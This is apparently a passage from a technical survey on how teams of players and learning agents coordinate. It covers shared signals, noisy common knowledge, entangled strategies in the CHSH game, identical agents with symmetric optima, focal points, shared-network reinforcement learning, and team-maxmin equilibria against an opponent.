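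*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) gives a general method for using information that everyone sees. The method introduces an imaginary planner who sees only the public information and gives each player a rule for acting on their private information. The team can then look for the best pair of rules separately for each public observation. The public signal helps because the players can use it to choose the fixed plan that suits the situation.

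### The common-knowledge matrix game

*Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment with a similar design. Two agents played a one-step game in which a fair coin selected one of two payoff matrices. The agents learned from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

In some rounds, a "common-knowledge bit" was set and both agents saw which matrix was in play. The matrix was then common knowledge, meaning that each agent knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. In the remaining rounds, chance decided separately for each agent whether it saw the matrix. The researchers adjusted this chance so that each agent saw the matrix in 75% of all rounds. For example, when the bit was set in half of the rounds, each agent had a 50% chance of seeing the matrix in the other half. This let the researchers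 vary how often the matrix was common knowledge without changing how often each agent saw it.

They compared four methods:

| Method | What the choices depend on |
|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic | Each agent's own observation |
| Joint action learning from common knowledge | Only what is common knowledge |
| MACKRL, the new method | Common knowledge, with the option of leaving each agent to use its own observation |
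| Central joint action learning | Both agents' observations combined |

As more of the observations became common knowledge, the independent agents' performance stayed the same, while the method using only common knowledge improved linearly. MACKRL matched the independent agents with no common knowledge, and matched both joint methods when every observation was common. In between, it beat the independent agents and the method using only common knowledge, but did worse than central control, which had the advantage of combining the agents' observations.

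In the lamp example, players who use only their own observations still gain from learning together, even if nobody tells them they have done so. The flat result for independent agents is therefore not a general rule, so whether they benefit must depend on the payoffs or on what they learn.

The experiment is evidence for the value of common information, not of shared randomness. Outside training, MACKRL's agents always took the action to which their policies assigned the highest probability, so they did not need a shared random seed to coordinate.

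### When the common signal is noisy

A common signal is less useful if the players can read it differently. Suppose both players rely on a display that shows which button to press. If the display is wrong one time in ten, they make the same mistake and earn 0.9 on average. If the display is always right but each player separately misreads it one time in ten, both read it correctly only 81% of the time and earn 0.81 on average.

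In the matching game, noise makes a shared coin worse than a fixed agreement. If each player independently misreads the coin one time in ten, they match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Players who have agreed to press A always match because they have no signal to misread.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested MACKRL under noise by randomly flipping the common-knowledge bit that each agent observed. Its performance fell gradually as the noise increased. They considered a flip probability of 0.1 or more rather extreme, since real sensor readings are usually close to the truth. If the flips are independent, the two agents' bits disagree 18% of the time at a flip probability of 0.1.

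Agents with different beliefs about what is common knowledge may also draw their actions from different probability distributions. To make the agents' actions match more often, the researchers gave both the same random number between 0 and 1. Each agent divided that range into one interval per action, with a length equal to the action's probability, and took the action whose interval contained the number. If one agent chooses the first of two actions with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, they disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. With separate random numbers, they would disagree half the time.

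This shortcut can fail badly when there are more actions. Suppose one agent chooses evenly among actions 1 to 10 and the other among actions 2 to 11. Their distributions overlap by 90%, but the second agent's action is always one higher than the first's, so they never agree. A more demanding method, due to Holenstein, guarantees that the probability of disagreement is at most 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the share of probability that does not overlap. In this example, δ is 0.1, so they would disagree at most about 18% of the time.

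Even with noisy bits, the best plan does not require a shared random number. Each agent's noisy bit is private information and the random number is unrelated to the world, so by the averaging argument some pair of deterministic rules does at least as well as any plan that uses the number. The number is useful only because the agents follow randomised policies.

*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that each see a different, noisy version of the game they are playing. Only the possible games and the way the noise works are common knowledge. The paper turns this into a standard coordination problem by treating the true game as an unknown state and each noisy version as a private observation. The agents also have to work with partners that trained separately, so they cannot rely on a plan agreed in advance. In the paper's experiments, training on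 noisy versions of many games enabled agents to coordinate well with new partners.

### Entangled signals and the CHSH game

Players who share quantum signals can beat every fixed plan, even though the signals carry no information about the world. The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. A referee gives each of two players a random bit, 0 or 1, and each replies with a bit without knowing what the other received. They win if their replies match, unless both received 1, in which case their replies must differ.

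With deterministic rules, the players can win on at most three of the four question pairs. Let a0 and a1 be player 1's replies to 0 and 1, and let b0 and b1 be player 2's. To win every time, they would need a0 = b0, a0 = b1, a1 = b0 and a1 ≠ b1. But the first three conditions make all four replies equal, which contradicts the last. If both players always reply 0, they win three times out of four, so the best possible winning probability is 3/4. By the averaging argument, shared randomness cannot raise it.

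Milchtaich describes how players who share a pair of entangled particles can win with probability cos²(π/8), or about 0.854. Each player measures the spin of one particle in a direction that depends on the question they received, and gets either "up" or "down". The two directions are 45° apart if both players received 1, and 135° apart otherwise. For a suitable pair of particles, the results agree with probability (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the directions, so they differ about 85.4% of the time at 45° and agree about 85.4% of the time at 135°. If the players reply according to their results, they have the same chance of winning for every pair of questions.

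The averaging argument fails for entangled particles because it assumes that each value of the signal determines how both players would answer every question, including those they did not receive. An ordinary signal does determine this. Measuring a particle in one direction changes its state, and no list of results fixed in advance can reproduce the probabilities for all possible pairs of measurements. The players still cannot use the particles to send each other messages, because each player's result is up half the time whatever the other measures.

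Gardiner and colleagues rank what players can do according to what they share. Applied to CHSH, their ranking gives:

| What the players can use | Highest probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Independent randomisation | 3/4 |
| Shared randomness | 3/4 |
| Entangled particles | About 0.854 |
| Any correlation that sends no message | 1 |
| Full communication | 1 |

Players could thus win every time without communicating if they shared a strong enough correlation, but quantum physics does not allow one. Work in control theory also showed that shared randomness cannot produce every correlation that is possible without messages. *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control* (2024) recounts how Anantharam and Borkar conjectured that it could, and then gave a counterexample.

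Entanglement does not help in the matching game or Hi-Lo, where a fixed plan already earns the maximum. Milchtaich proves that if each player has only one measurement available, quantum signals achieve nothing that ordinary signals cannot. Entanglement can help only if players have private information on which to base their choice of measurement, and even then it may not. Deshpande and Kulkarni studied two players who jointly estimate an unknown state from noisy observations. Entanglement improved the estimate only if the observations were informative enough, neither player was much better informed than the other, and the relative importance of the two possible states was within a certain range.

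Learning agents can discover these strategies. Dahia and Szabo (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CHSH in a noiseless simulation. Agents with ordinary neural networks won at most 75% of the time, as did agents with quantum circuits but no entanglement. Only agents that shared entangled particles consistently did better, approaching 85.4%. The gain therefore came from entanglement, not from quantum circuits alone.

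Gardiner and colleagues also trained agents on CHSH, and some runs never got above a win rate of 3/4, the most that fixed plans can achieve. When the agents were rewarded for varying their choices during training, every run passed 3/4. Gardiner and colleagues then studied a task in which two routers send customers to servers, each knowing how long its own customer's request will take but not the other's. The servers work on a background task when they have no customers, and the routers try to maximise that work without making customers wait too long. For most levels of background work, routers that shared entanglement learned strategies with shorter waits than the best known strategies using shared randomness.

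## Players who cannot tell themselves or their options apart

A team can do without a shared signal by always playing the best of the plans the signal selects, but only if the players can carry out that plan without the signal. Two copies of the same program cannot carry out "you drive home and I drive to work", because nothing determines which copy is "you". A similar problem arises when players can tell each other apart but have no common names for their options.

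### Two identical taxis

The two self-driving taxis had to take the same trip because each group of passengers needed both. Emmons and colleagues also consider groups small enough to fit in one taxi. The team then earns 2 if the taxis take different trips, but only 1 if they take the same trip, because the other group gets no ride.

| | Taxi 2 drives home | Taxi 2 drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi 1 drives home** | 1 | 2 |
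| **Taxi 1 drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose both taxis drive to work with the same probability p. They take different trips with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

1 + 2p(1 − p).

The team's expected payoff is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.5, so identical taxis can do no better than toss fair coins. A dispatcher who sends one taxi home and the other to work earns the team 2. The covariance formula gives the same gain of 1/2, since the payoff factor is 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −2 and the covariance is −1/4.

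With the large groups, the expected payoff is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so tossing fair coins is the worst identical strategy instead of the best. Those taxis don't need a dispatcher, because two copies of the same program can both always drive home. Identical players earn less only when they should do different things.

Taxis that differ in a relevant way may not need a dispatcher either. In another version of the game, taxi 1 has a permit only for the workplace and taxi 2 only for the residential area. If taxi 1 drives to the workplace with probability p and taxi 2 does so with probability q, the expected payoff is 1 + p − q. Taxi 1 should therefore always drive to the workplace and taxi 2 to the residential area, whatever the other does.

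A coin that both taxis can see does not help identical taxis. Whether it lands heads or tails, they follow the same rule, so they drive to work with the same probability and earn at most 1.5 on average. To help, a signal must show each taxi something different. In 2026 experiments by Patil and colleagues, identical agents created such a signal by showing each other random numbers. Suppose each taxi rolls a k-sided die and shows the other the result. The taxi with the higher number drives to work and the other drives home. If they tie, each tosses a private coin to decide. They tie with probability 1/k, so they earn 2 − 1/(2k) on average, which is 1.75 with coins (k = 2) and about 1.92 with six-sided dice.

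Identical players can also make some use of differences in their circumstances. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two robots that reach a resource only one can use. Each acts cautiously or aggressively. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are cautious, they leave it to chance, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with a high need and 4 to one with a low need. Each robot is equally likely to have either level of need and knows only its own.

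If each robot is aggressive with probability x when its need is high, and cautious otherwise, the team's expected payoff is 5 + x/2 − 3x²/2. The best value of x is 1/6, which gives about 5.04. (The paper prints 4.28, but two robots that are always cautious already average 5.) If the robots could agree that only robot 1 is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, they would average 5.25. Compared with always being cautious, acting on private information without this division of roles therefore brings only a sixth of the gain.

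### More players and more tasks

Suppose n players each choose one of n tasks, and the team earns 1 only if they cover every task. Of the n^n possible combinations of choices, n! give each task exactly one player. If all the players choose at random with equal probabilities, they therefore succeed with probability

n!/n^n.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) call this the permutation game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With two players it is the XOR game, and with four players only 24 of the 256 combinations of actions earn a reward.

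The best identical strategy is for each player to choose every task with equal probability. If each player chooses task k with probability p_k, the team succeeds with probability n! times the product of all the p_k. Because the p_k add up to 1, this product is largest when they are equal. In the meeting game, equal probabilities were the worst identical strategy, succeeding with probability 1/m^(n−1).

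The loss depends heavily on whether partial success counts.

| Players and tasks | Probability of covering every task | Average share of tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.094 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.038 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 65% |

The probability that no player picks a given task is (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. A large team that is paid for each task it covers therefore earns almost two thirds of the maximum on average, while one that must cover every task almost always fails. The taxis are paid per trip, so on average they earn 75% of their maximum of 2. With a list that gives each player a different number, either kind of team would earn the full payoff.

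### Why one player cannot repair the loss

If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the team earns an average of 1.5 whatever the other taxi does, so two coin-tossing taxis are in a Nash equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, in any common-payoff game, a local optimum among symmetric strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Strategies are symmetric if players who could change places without affecting the payoffs all use the same strategy. They are a local optimum if no small change that preserves this symmetry raises the expected payoff. The theorem is surprising because its condition concerns only small changes, yet it rules out a gain from any change that one player makes alone, however large.

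The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at a local optimum, but one of them could raise the expected payoff by g by switching to action a. Let all m players in the same position switch to a with a small probability ε, and otherwise play as before. The probability that exactly one of them switches is close to mε, and that switch gains g. Several may switch at once and do great damage, but the probability of that shrinks in proportion to ε². For a small enough ε, the gain outweighs the damage, so this small symmetric change raises the expected payoff. This contradicts the assumption that the players were at a local optimum.

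For example, suppose both taxis drive to work with probability 0.4, for an expected payoff of 1.48. If only one switched to always driving to work, the expected payoff would rise by 0.12, to 1.6. Now let each taxi make this switch with probability 0.1. With probability 0.18, exactly one switches and the expected payoff rises by 0.12. With probability 0.01, both switch and it falls by 0.48, because they then take the same trip and earn 1. The net gain is 0.18 × 0.12 − 0.01 × 0.48 = 0.0168. If both were certain to switch, they would lose 0.48, so the argument works only when the probability of switching is small.

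The converse of the theorem is false, because the coin-tossing taxis with large groups are in a Nash equilibrium but not at a local optimum.

The theorem matters for training because developers often give several learning agents one set of parameters. If training reaches a symmetric local optimum, retraining one agent while the others stay fixed cannot raise the team's payoff, so at least two agents have to change. The result still holds approximately when payoffs are slightly wrong. If every payoff is off by at most ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating alone. But the proof assumes that an agent can move a little probability onto any single action, and agents that draw their actions from a bell curve, for instance, cannot do that.

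### When a joint change helps

If the taxis drive to work with separate probabilities p and q, their expected payoff is

3/2 − 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If only one taxi moves its probability p away from 1/2, the payoff does not change. If one taxi moves to 0.6 and the other to 0.4, the payoff rises to 1.52, but if both move to 0.6, it falls to 1.48. The team gains only when the taxis move in opposite directions, and identical taxis have no way to decide which should move up.

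Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from certain degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum withstands every small joint change, including changes that treat players differently, exactly when it involves no randomising. At a deterministic optimum, a player who strays alone with a small probability lowers the payoff in proportion to that probability. Any benefit from two players straying together is proportional to the product of their probabilities, which is much smaller. At a mixed optimum, lone changes do not lower the payoff as long as players keep to the actions they already use, so even a small joint benefit raises it.

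A game is degenerate if mixing makes no difference, or if at least two players could each abandon a deterministic equilibrium without loss. Suppose each of two players chooses a, b or c. They earn 1 if either chooses a, slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. The best symmetric plan is for both to choose a. But either player can switch from a without loss if the other stays, so the expected payoff rises if one moves a little probability from a to b while the other moves a little from a to c.

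A stable symmetric optimum may still fall short of the best payoff. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only 39% of the time. For a small ε, the best strategy that all ten can share is therefore to choose a. No small joint change improves on this, because the robots can reach the better outcome only if all ten abandon a together. Assigning b to one robot and c to the rest would raise the payoff by only ε.

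To see how common unstable optima are, the researchers generated 100 games of each size, from two to five players and two to five options, with every payoff drawn at random. They searched for the best symmetric strategy in each game with 20 runs of two algorithms. The best strategy they found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size.

The figure of 36% comes from the games with two players and two options. In these games, mixing is best only if choosing differently pays more than either way of choosing alike. The three payoffs are drawn from the same distribution, so this happens a third of the time. In a second set of games, players always earned the most by all choosing the same option, and no optimum was unstable. The share of unstable optima in practice therefore depends on how often a team needs its members to do different things, which games with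 random payoffs don't measure.

Instability can greatly reduce payoffs if all the players react at the same time. If two coin-tossing taxis each come to think that the work trip pays a tiny amount more, both drive to work and their payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. In the unstable random games, Emmons and colleagues made tiny changes to the payoffs, chosen to do the most damage, and let all the players switch to their best responses at once. The expected payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game. These are worst cases, and players who responded one after another would avoid the losses.

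### Positions, names and focal points

Players can take different roles without being completely distinguishable. Emmons and colleagues describe four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each beside a group of guests. Each group can reach its own butler and the two neighbouring ones. It contributes 2 to the team's payoff if it can get both food and drink, 1 if only drink, and 0 if it cannot get drink. If all four butlers must follow the same strategy, they do best by each holding drink with probability 0.59 and food otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1.66 per group. If they know which diagonal of the square they stand on, the pair on one diagonal can hold food and the other pair drink, and every group then contributes 2. Butlers at opposite corners still behave identically, but this does not lower the payoff because every group can reach butlers from both pairs.

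Options can also lack distinguishing features. In the matching game, the plan "we both press A" works only if both players mean the same button by A. They have no such shared label if each has a panel of unmarked buttons, arranged in an order the other does not know. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) characterise optimal play when people with identical preferences face such coordination problems repeatedly. They call a plan "attainable" if it treats a player's indistinguishable options alike and gives identical strategies to players whose positions are indistinguishable.

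In a single round with k unmarked buttons, the players can match only with probability 1/k. A public coin does not help, because a rule such as "A on heads" requires shared names for the buttons, which the players lack. A light that came on beside the corresponding button on each panel would let them match every time.

Real options usually have some distinguishing feature. A focal point is an option that stands out to each player and that each expects the other to notice, like Grand Central Station in Schelling's question about where to meet in New York. The feature can be a word, a colour, a symbol or a place in a layout, and it need not affect the payoffs. Suppose two people must pick the same one of five boxes, four of them white and one red. They always match if both look for the odd one out, but only a quarter of the time if each picks a white box at random.

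Experiments confirm that people use the labels on their options to match more often than they would by choosing at random. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) is an early example. It studied pure coordination games, in which every way of matching gives the same payoff. Only the labels distinguish the equilibria in these games, so the players' success must come from knowledge outside the payoff matrix. A focal point can therefore replace a mediator only for players who share that knowledge.

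### Using past rounds

Players who meet repeatedly and can see each other's past choices can use those choices to name their options. After a round, they can identify an otherwise unmarked button as "the one we both pressed" or "the one neither of us pressed".

In *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, Goyal and Janssen (1996) describe the strategies that Haller and Crawford propose. With two options, both players choose by private coin toss until their choices match, then repeat that choice. With three options, they choose at random in the first round and repeat their choices if they match. If they don't match, they have used two different options, so both choose the third from the second round on.

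A miss is less useful with two options than with three. With two, one player must now switch and the other must stay, because they miss again if both switch or both stay. Like the two identical taxis, they need to do different things but cannot agree on who does which. With three options, both can follow the same instruction, which is to choose the option that neither of them chose.

A fourth option makes coordination harder again. If the players fail to match, two unused options remain that they cannot tell apart, so their probability of matching in each later round is at most 1/2.

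| | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of matching in round 1** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **Probability of matching in round 2** | 3/4 | 1 | 5/8 |
| **Average number of misses before the first match** | 1 | 2/3 | 3/2 |

Two options are better than three if the players meet only once. Over two rounds, however, they match 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 times on average with three options, compared with 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4 times with two.

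Goyal and Janssen object that these strategies usually rely on a convention the players have not yet established. Suppose two players have just matched in the game with two options. If both repeat their choices, or both alternate between the options, they will keep matching and earn the maximum from then on. If one repeats and the other alternates, they miss in the next round. A past success therefore gives one player a reason to repeat a choice only if the other player will respond to it in the same way.

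This difficulty disappears with three options. After a match, the players cannot tell the two unused options apart, so only repeating their earlier choice guarantees another match. Goyal and Janssen accept that players who each look for the best joint plan will coordinate in this case, because there is only one such plan. With four options there is more than one, since after a miss the players could each toss a coin to choose between the two unused options, or do the same with the two used ones.

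Even repeating "the same choice as before" depends on a shared language. In an example that Goyal and Janssen adapt from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, one player uses a word that refers to the top option until a certain date and the bottom option afterwards. After that date, both players repeat what each calls the same choice, but they pick different options, and each accuses the other of having switched.

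Players who learn from evidence still need some common starting point. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will press B for some number of rounds and then switch to A for ever. Player 1 thinks the switch has a 2/3 chance of happening in round 1 and, if it hasn't happened yet, a 2/3 chance of happening in the next round. However often player 2 presses B, player 1 still thinks A has a 2/3 chance of coming next, and so presses A. If player 2 always presses B, they never match.

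The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Their result requires, roughly, that the players' initial beliefs give some probability to what the others will actually do. Player 1's beliefs do not meet this requirement, because they give no probability to "always B". For Goyal and Janssen, the requirement is itself a convention about which patterns of play to take seriously. Their objection is strong against the claim that rationality alone produces conventions, but it matters less to a team whose members already share a language and a habit of repeating what worked.

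*An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports evidence that people sometimes learn optimally from past rounds when the task makes few mental demands and they have little information. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks made this learning harder, and players did not always use the optimal strategy even when there was only one. The advantage of a third option is therefore partly theoretical, since it depends on both players noticing which option a miss has singled out.

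### Learning agents with shared parameters

Developers who train a team of agents often use one neural network for all of them, which reduces the number of parameters and lets the agents learn from each other's experience. If the agents also observe the same things, they are like the identical taxis. Fu and colleagues show that such agents earn at most 1/2 in the XOR game, because each agent chooses the first action with the same probability p and they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p). Agents with separate networks can learn to take different roles and earn 1.

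A less resource-intensive remedy is to keep one network and give it each agent's number as an extra input. The researchers tested this in a game they call Bridge, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and each must reach the other's starting point. The agents lose reward for every moment they are away from their goals. One has to wait while the other crosses, because they block each other if both enter the bridge. Agents with a shared network and no numbers averaged −0.64, whereas agents with numbers or separate networks reached −0.48, the best possible reward.

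Numbers also helped in combat scenarios from the video game *StarCraft*, where agents with numbers won more often than agents without them on nine of the ten maps that Fu and colleagues tested. On a map where five units fight six, agents with numbers won 89% of the time and agents without them won 35%. Units stand in different places and see different things, so they are not fully identical even without numbers, and some of the improvement may not come from assigning roles. Agents with separate networks did badly on several maps with many units, winning 13% of the time on one where numbered agents won 91%. The researchers attribute this to the greater number of parameters.

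Value decomposition methods fail at the XOR game for a different reason. Each agent learns a score for each of its own actions, and the method combines these scores into an estimate of the team's payoff. The method requires the team's best combination to be the one in which every agent takes its highest-scoring action. But the XOR game has two best combinations, and each agent takes a different action in each. If an agent scores one action higher, the method misses one of the two solutions, and if both agents score their actions equally, it rates all four combinations equally. Giving the agents separate networks does not help, because the scores still cannot represent the payoffs.

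These results date from 2022, but the same limit applies to newer learning algorithms if they keep the agents identical. Giving each agent a fixed number serves the same purpose as the random numbers that Patil and colleagues' agents shared, and is simpler, provided someone assigns the numbers before play and no two agents get the same one.

### Agents that trained separately

Agents that have learned different roles can fail when they are grouped with agents from other teams. In the four-player permutation game, Fu and colleagues found that agents with separate networks always settled on just one of the 24 solutions. Which one they settle on can depend on how the networks are initialised. Suppose training is equally likely to end at any of the 24, and a new team takes one agent from each of four training runs. Each agent's choice is fixed, but the four choices are as unrelated as if the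 agents had randomised independently. The new team therefore has a 24/256 chance of success, or about 9%, although each original team always succeeded.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this kind of loss in more complicated games in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random numbers that started each run, and compared the total reward of agents that had trained together with that of agents paired from different runs. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfinding each must reach a destination. The last column of the table gives the loss after a different form of training.

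| Game | Reward, same run | Reward, different runs | Loss | Loss with varied partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laser tag, small map** | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| **Laser tag, larger map** | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| **Gathering** | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| **Pathfinding** | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

The loss in laser tag grew as the map became larger and the agents could see less of it. There was almost no loss in gathering and pathfinding, presumably because agents can do well in those games without coordinating. The laser tag results show how far an agent can come to depend on the habits of the only partner it has played with. They do not measure a pure failure to coordinate, because each agent scores its own points and so the game is not a common-payoff one.

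To reduce this dependence, Lanctot and colleagues trained each agent with a mixture of partners at different stages of learning. On the small laser tag map, the reward with familiar partners fell slightly, from 30.44 to 28.20, while the reward with unfamiliar partners rose from 20.03 to 26.63.

Later researchers made coordination with unfamiliar partners a goal in itself, called zero-shot coordination. Other-play, a method that Anwar and colleagues build on, shuffles a game's interchangeable features during training so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary conventions. In the earlier game with four options worth 10 and one worth 9, two agents trained without shuffling can learn to meet at one particular 10. If training shuffles the 10s differently for each agent, they cannot settle on one, so they learn to choose the 9. An agent from another run will have learned the same thing, because the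 9 is the only option that stands out in every run.

Other-play depends on knowing which features of the game are interchangeable, and agents with different pictures of the game can identify different ones. Anwar and colleagues give the example of rescue robots from several manufacturers, fitted with different sensors, that meet in an earthquake zone. One of their methods first trains a varied population of agents and then trains a new agent to work with all of them, spending more time on the partners that are hardest to work with. The researchers had to introduce the differences between the agents' pictures gradually, because agents that faced them in full from the start failed to learn good strategies.

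## Teams that must stay unpredictable to an opponent

An agreed fixed plan can replace a shared signal only if nothing reacts to the plan, but an opponent does. If two guards always watch the same gate, a thief who learns this will use the other one. Such a team has to randomise, and its members still have to match their choices.

### Team matching pennies

Two teammates and an opponent each choose heads or tails without seeing the others' choices. The team earns 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. The opponent wants the team to earn as little as possible.

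| | Opponent chooses heads | Opponent chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Both teammates choose heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Both teammates choose tails** | 0 | 1 |
| **The teammates differ** | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists judge a team's plan by what it guarantees. They assume the opponent knows the plan and its probabilities, but not the results of the team's random draws, and makes the choice that is worst for the team. The plan "we both choose heads" guarantees 0, because the opponent will choose tails.

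Suppose the teammates randomise independently and choose heads with probabilities p and q. They earn pq on average if the opponent chooses heads and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the opponent chooses tails, so they are guaranteed only the smaller of these numbers. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16. The smaller number is therefore at most 1/4, which the teammates reach if each privately flips a fair coin.

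If the teammates instead follow one fair coin that the opponent cannot see, they both choose heads half of the time and both choose tails the other half, so they earn 1/2 on average whatever the opponent does. No plan guarantees more, because the probabilities of "both heads" and "both tails" add to at most 1, so the smaller is at most 1/2. The covariance formula gives the same gain of 1/4, since the payoff factor is 1 against either choice and the covariance is 1/4.

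A single player facing this opponent could also guarantee 1/2. Adding a teammate therefore leaves this guarantee unchanged if the two share a secret coin flip, but halves it if they do not.

### Who commits first

The result changes if the opponent has to commit to its probabilities first. Suppose the team knows that the opponent will choose heads with probability z. Both teammates can then choose the more likely side and earn the larger of z and 1 − z. The opponent's best option is to toss a fair coin, which holds the team to 1/2. The team doesn't need to randomise, because the opponent can no longer change its probabilities in response to the team's plan.

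| Most the team can expect | Team commits first | Opponent commits first |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent randomisation** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Correlated plans** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In a two-player game of pure conflict, the minimax theorem says that the order of commitment makes no difference if both players can randomise. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) shows that the theorem holds for a team with correlated plans but fails for one whose members randomise independently. With a shared source of randomness, the team is in effect one player whose options are whole combinations of choices, and its expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of those combinations. Members who randomise independently cannot produce every mixture of combinations. They can play "both heads" or "both tails", for example, but not an even mixture of the two.

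If all three players toss private fair coins, they are in a Nash equilibrium. A teammate who switches to always choosing heads, while the other two keep tossing coins, still earns 1/4. If both teammates switched, they would earn 1/2 against the opponent's fair coin, but an opponent who learned of the switch would choose tails, and they would earn 0.

### The team-maxmin value

A team's team-maxmin value is the most it can guarantee when its members randomise independently. In team matching pennies, this value is 1/4. Von Stengel and Koller introduced the concept in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997) and proved that any team strategies reaching this value are part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no equilibrium gives the team more. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the proof that such an equilibrium exists to games with infinitely many options.

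No equilibrium gives the team more than the best payoff it can guarantee. In any equilibrium, the opponent does as much harm as possible, so the team earns exactly what its strategies guarantee.

Iimura's proof that the team's best strategies belong to an equilibrium resembles the proof that a symmetric team at a local optimum is in equilibrium. Suppose no strategy of the opponent would complete an equilibrium. Then, by the minimax theorem, there is a change of strategy for each teammate such that the payoffs from making each change alone average more than the team's guarantee, whatever the opponent does. As in the proof for symmetric teams, the guarantee rises if every teammate adopts their change with a small enough probability, which contradicts the assumption that it was already the highest possible.

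The equilibrium protects the opponent only against teammates who deviate one at a time, as von Stengel and Koller stressed. The team can also end up in a much worse equilibrium. If both teammates choose tails and the opponent chooses heads, the team earns 0, and neither teammate can raise that by changing its choice alone. Even a team that cannot share a random source therefore benefits from agreeing on its probabilities in advance.

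### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, define the price of uncorrelation as the value a team can guarantee with a correlated plan divided by its team-maxmin value. In team matching pennies it is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. They prove that, with n players including the opponent, m options for each player and no negative payoffs, the price is at most

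m^(n−2).

Some games reach this limit. In one such game, every player chooses among m options, and the team earns 1 only if all n players, including the opponent, choose the same one. If the teammates share a secret random source, they can draw one option at random and all choose it, which matches the opponent with probability 1/m. If they randomise independently, their best strategy is to give every option equal probability, and all n − 1 of them then match the opponent with probability 1/m^(n−1). Coordinated play therefore earns m^(n−2) times as much on average.

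| Price of uncorrelation | 2 options | 3 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teammates (n = 3)** | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **3 teammates (n = 4)** | 4 | 9 | 100 |
| **4 teammates (n = 5)** | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |

To show that the loss from independent play is never greater, Basilico and colleagues turn any correlated plan into independent strategies. Teammate 1 makes each choice with the same probability as in the correlated plan. Every other teammate chooses with equal probability among the options the plan ever gives them.

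If a combination of choices has probability P under the correlated plan, teammate 1 makes their part of it with probability at least P, and each of the other n − 2 teammates makes theirs with probability at least 1/m. The combination therefore occurs with probability at least P/m^(n−2). Any new combinations have payoffs of at least zero, so against every choice by the opponent the team keeps at least a fraction 1/m^(n−2) of what the correlated plan earned.

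In team matching pennies, the construction replaces the shared coin with two private fair coins. The guarantee falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the full factor of 2 that the bound allows. With three teammates, it produces three private coins, and the guarantee falls from 1/2 to 1/8, a factor of 4.

The construction does not always give the best independent strategies. Suppose matching on tails is worth 2 instead of 1. The best correlated plan is "both heads" with probability 2/3 and "both tails" with probability 1/3, which guarantees 2/3. Under the construction, teammate 1 chooses heads with probability 2/3 and teammate 2 with probability 1/2, which guarantees 1/3. The teammates do slightly better if each independently chooses heads with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.586. This guarantees 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343, so the best correlated plan guarantees about 1.94 times as much as the best independent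 play.

The ratio of the team's payoff from coordinated play to its payoff from independent randomisation can make the same loss look large or small, depending on the baseline payoff. If team matching pennies paid the team an extra 1 in every outcome, this ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, although the team would still lose 1/4 by randomising independently.

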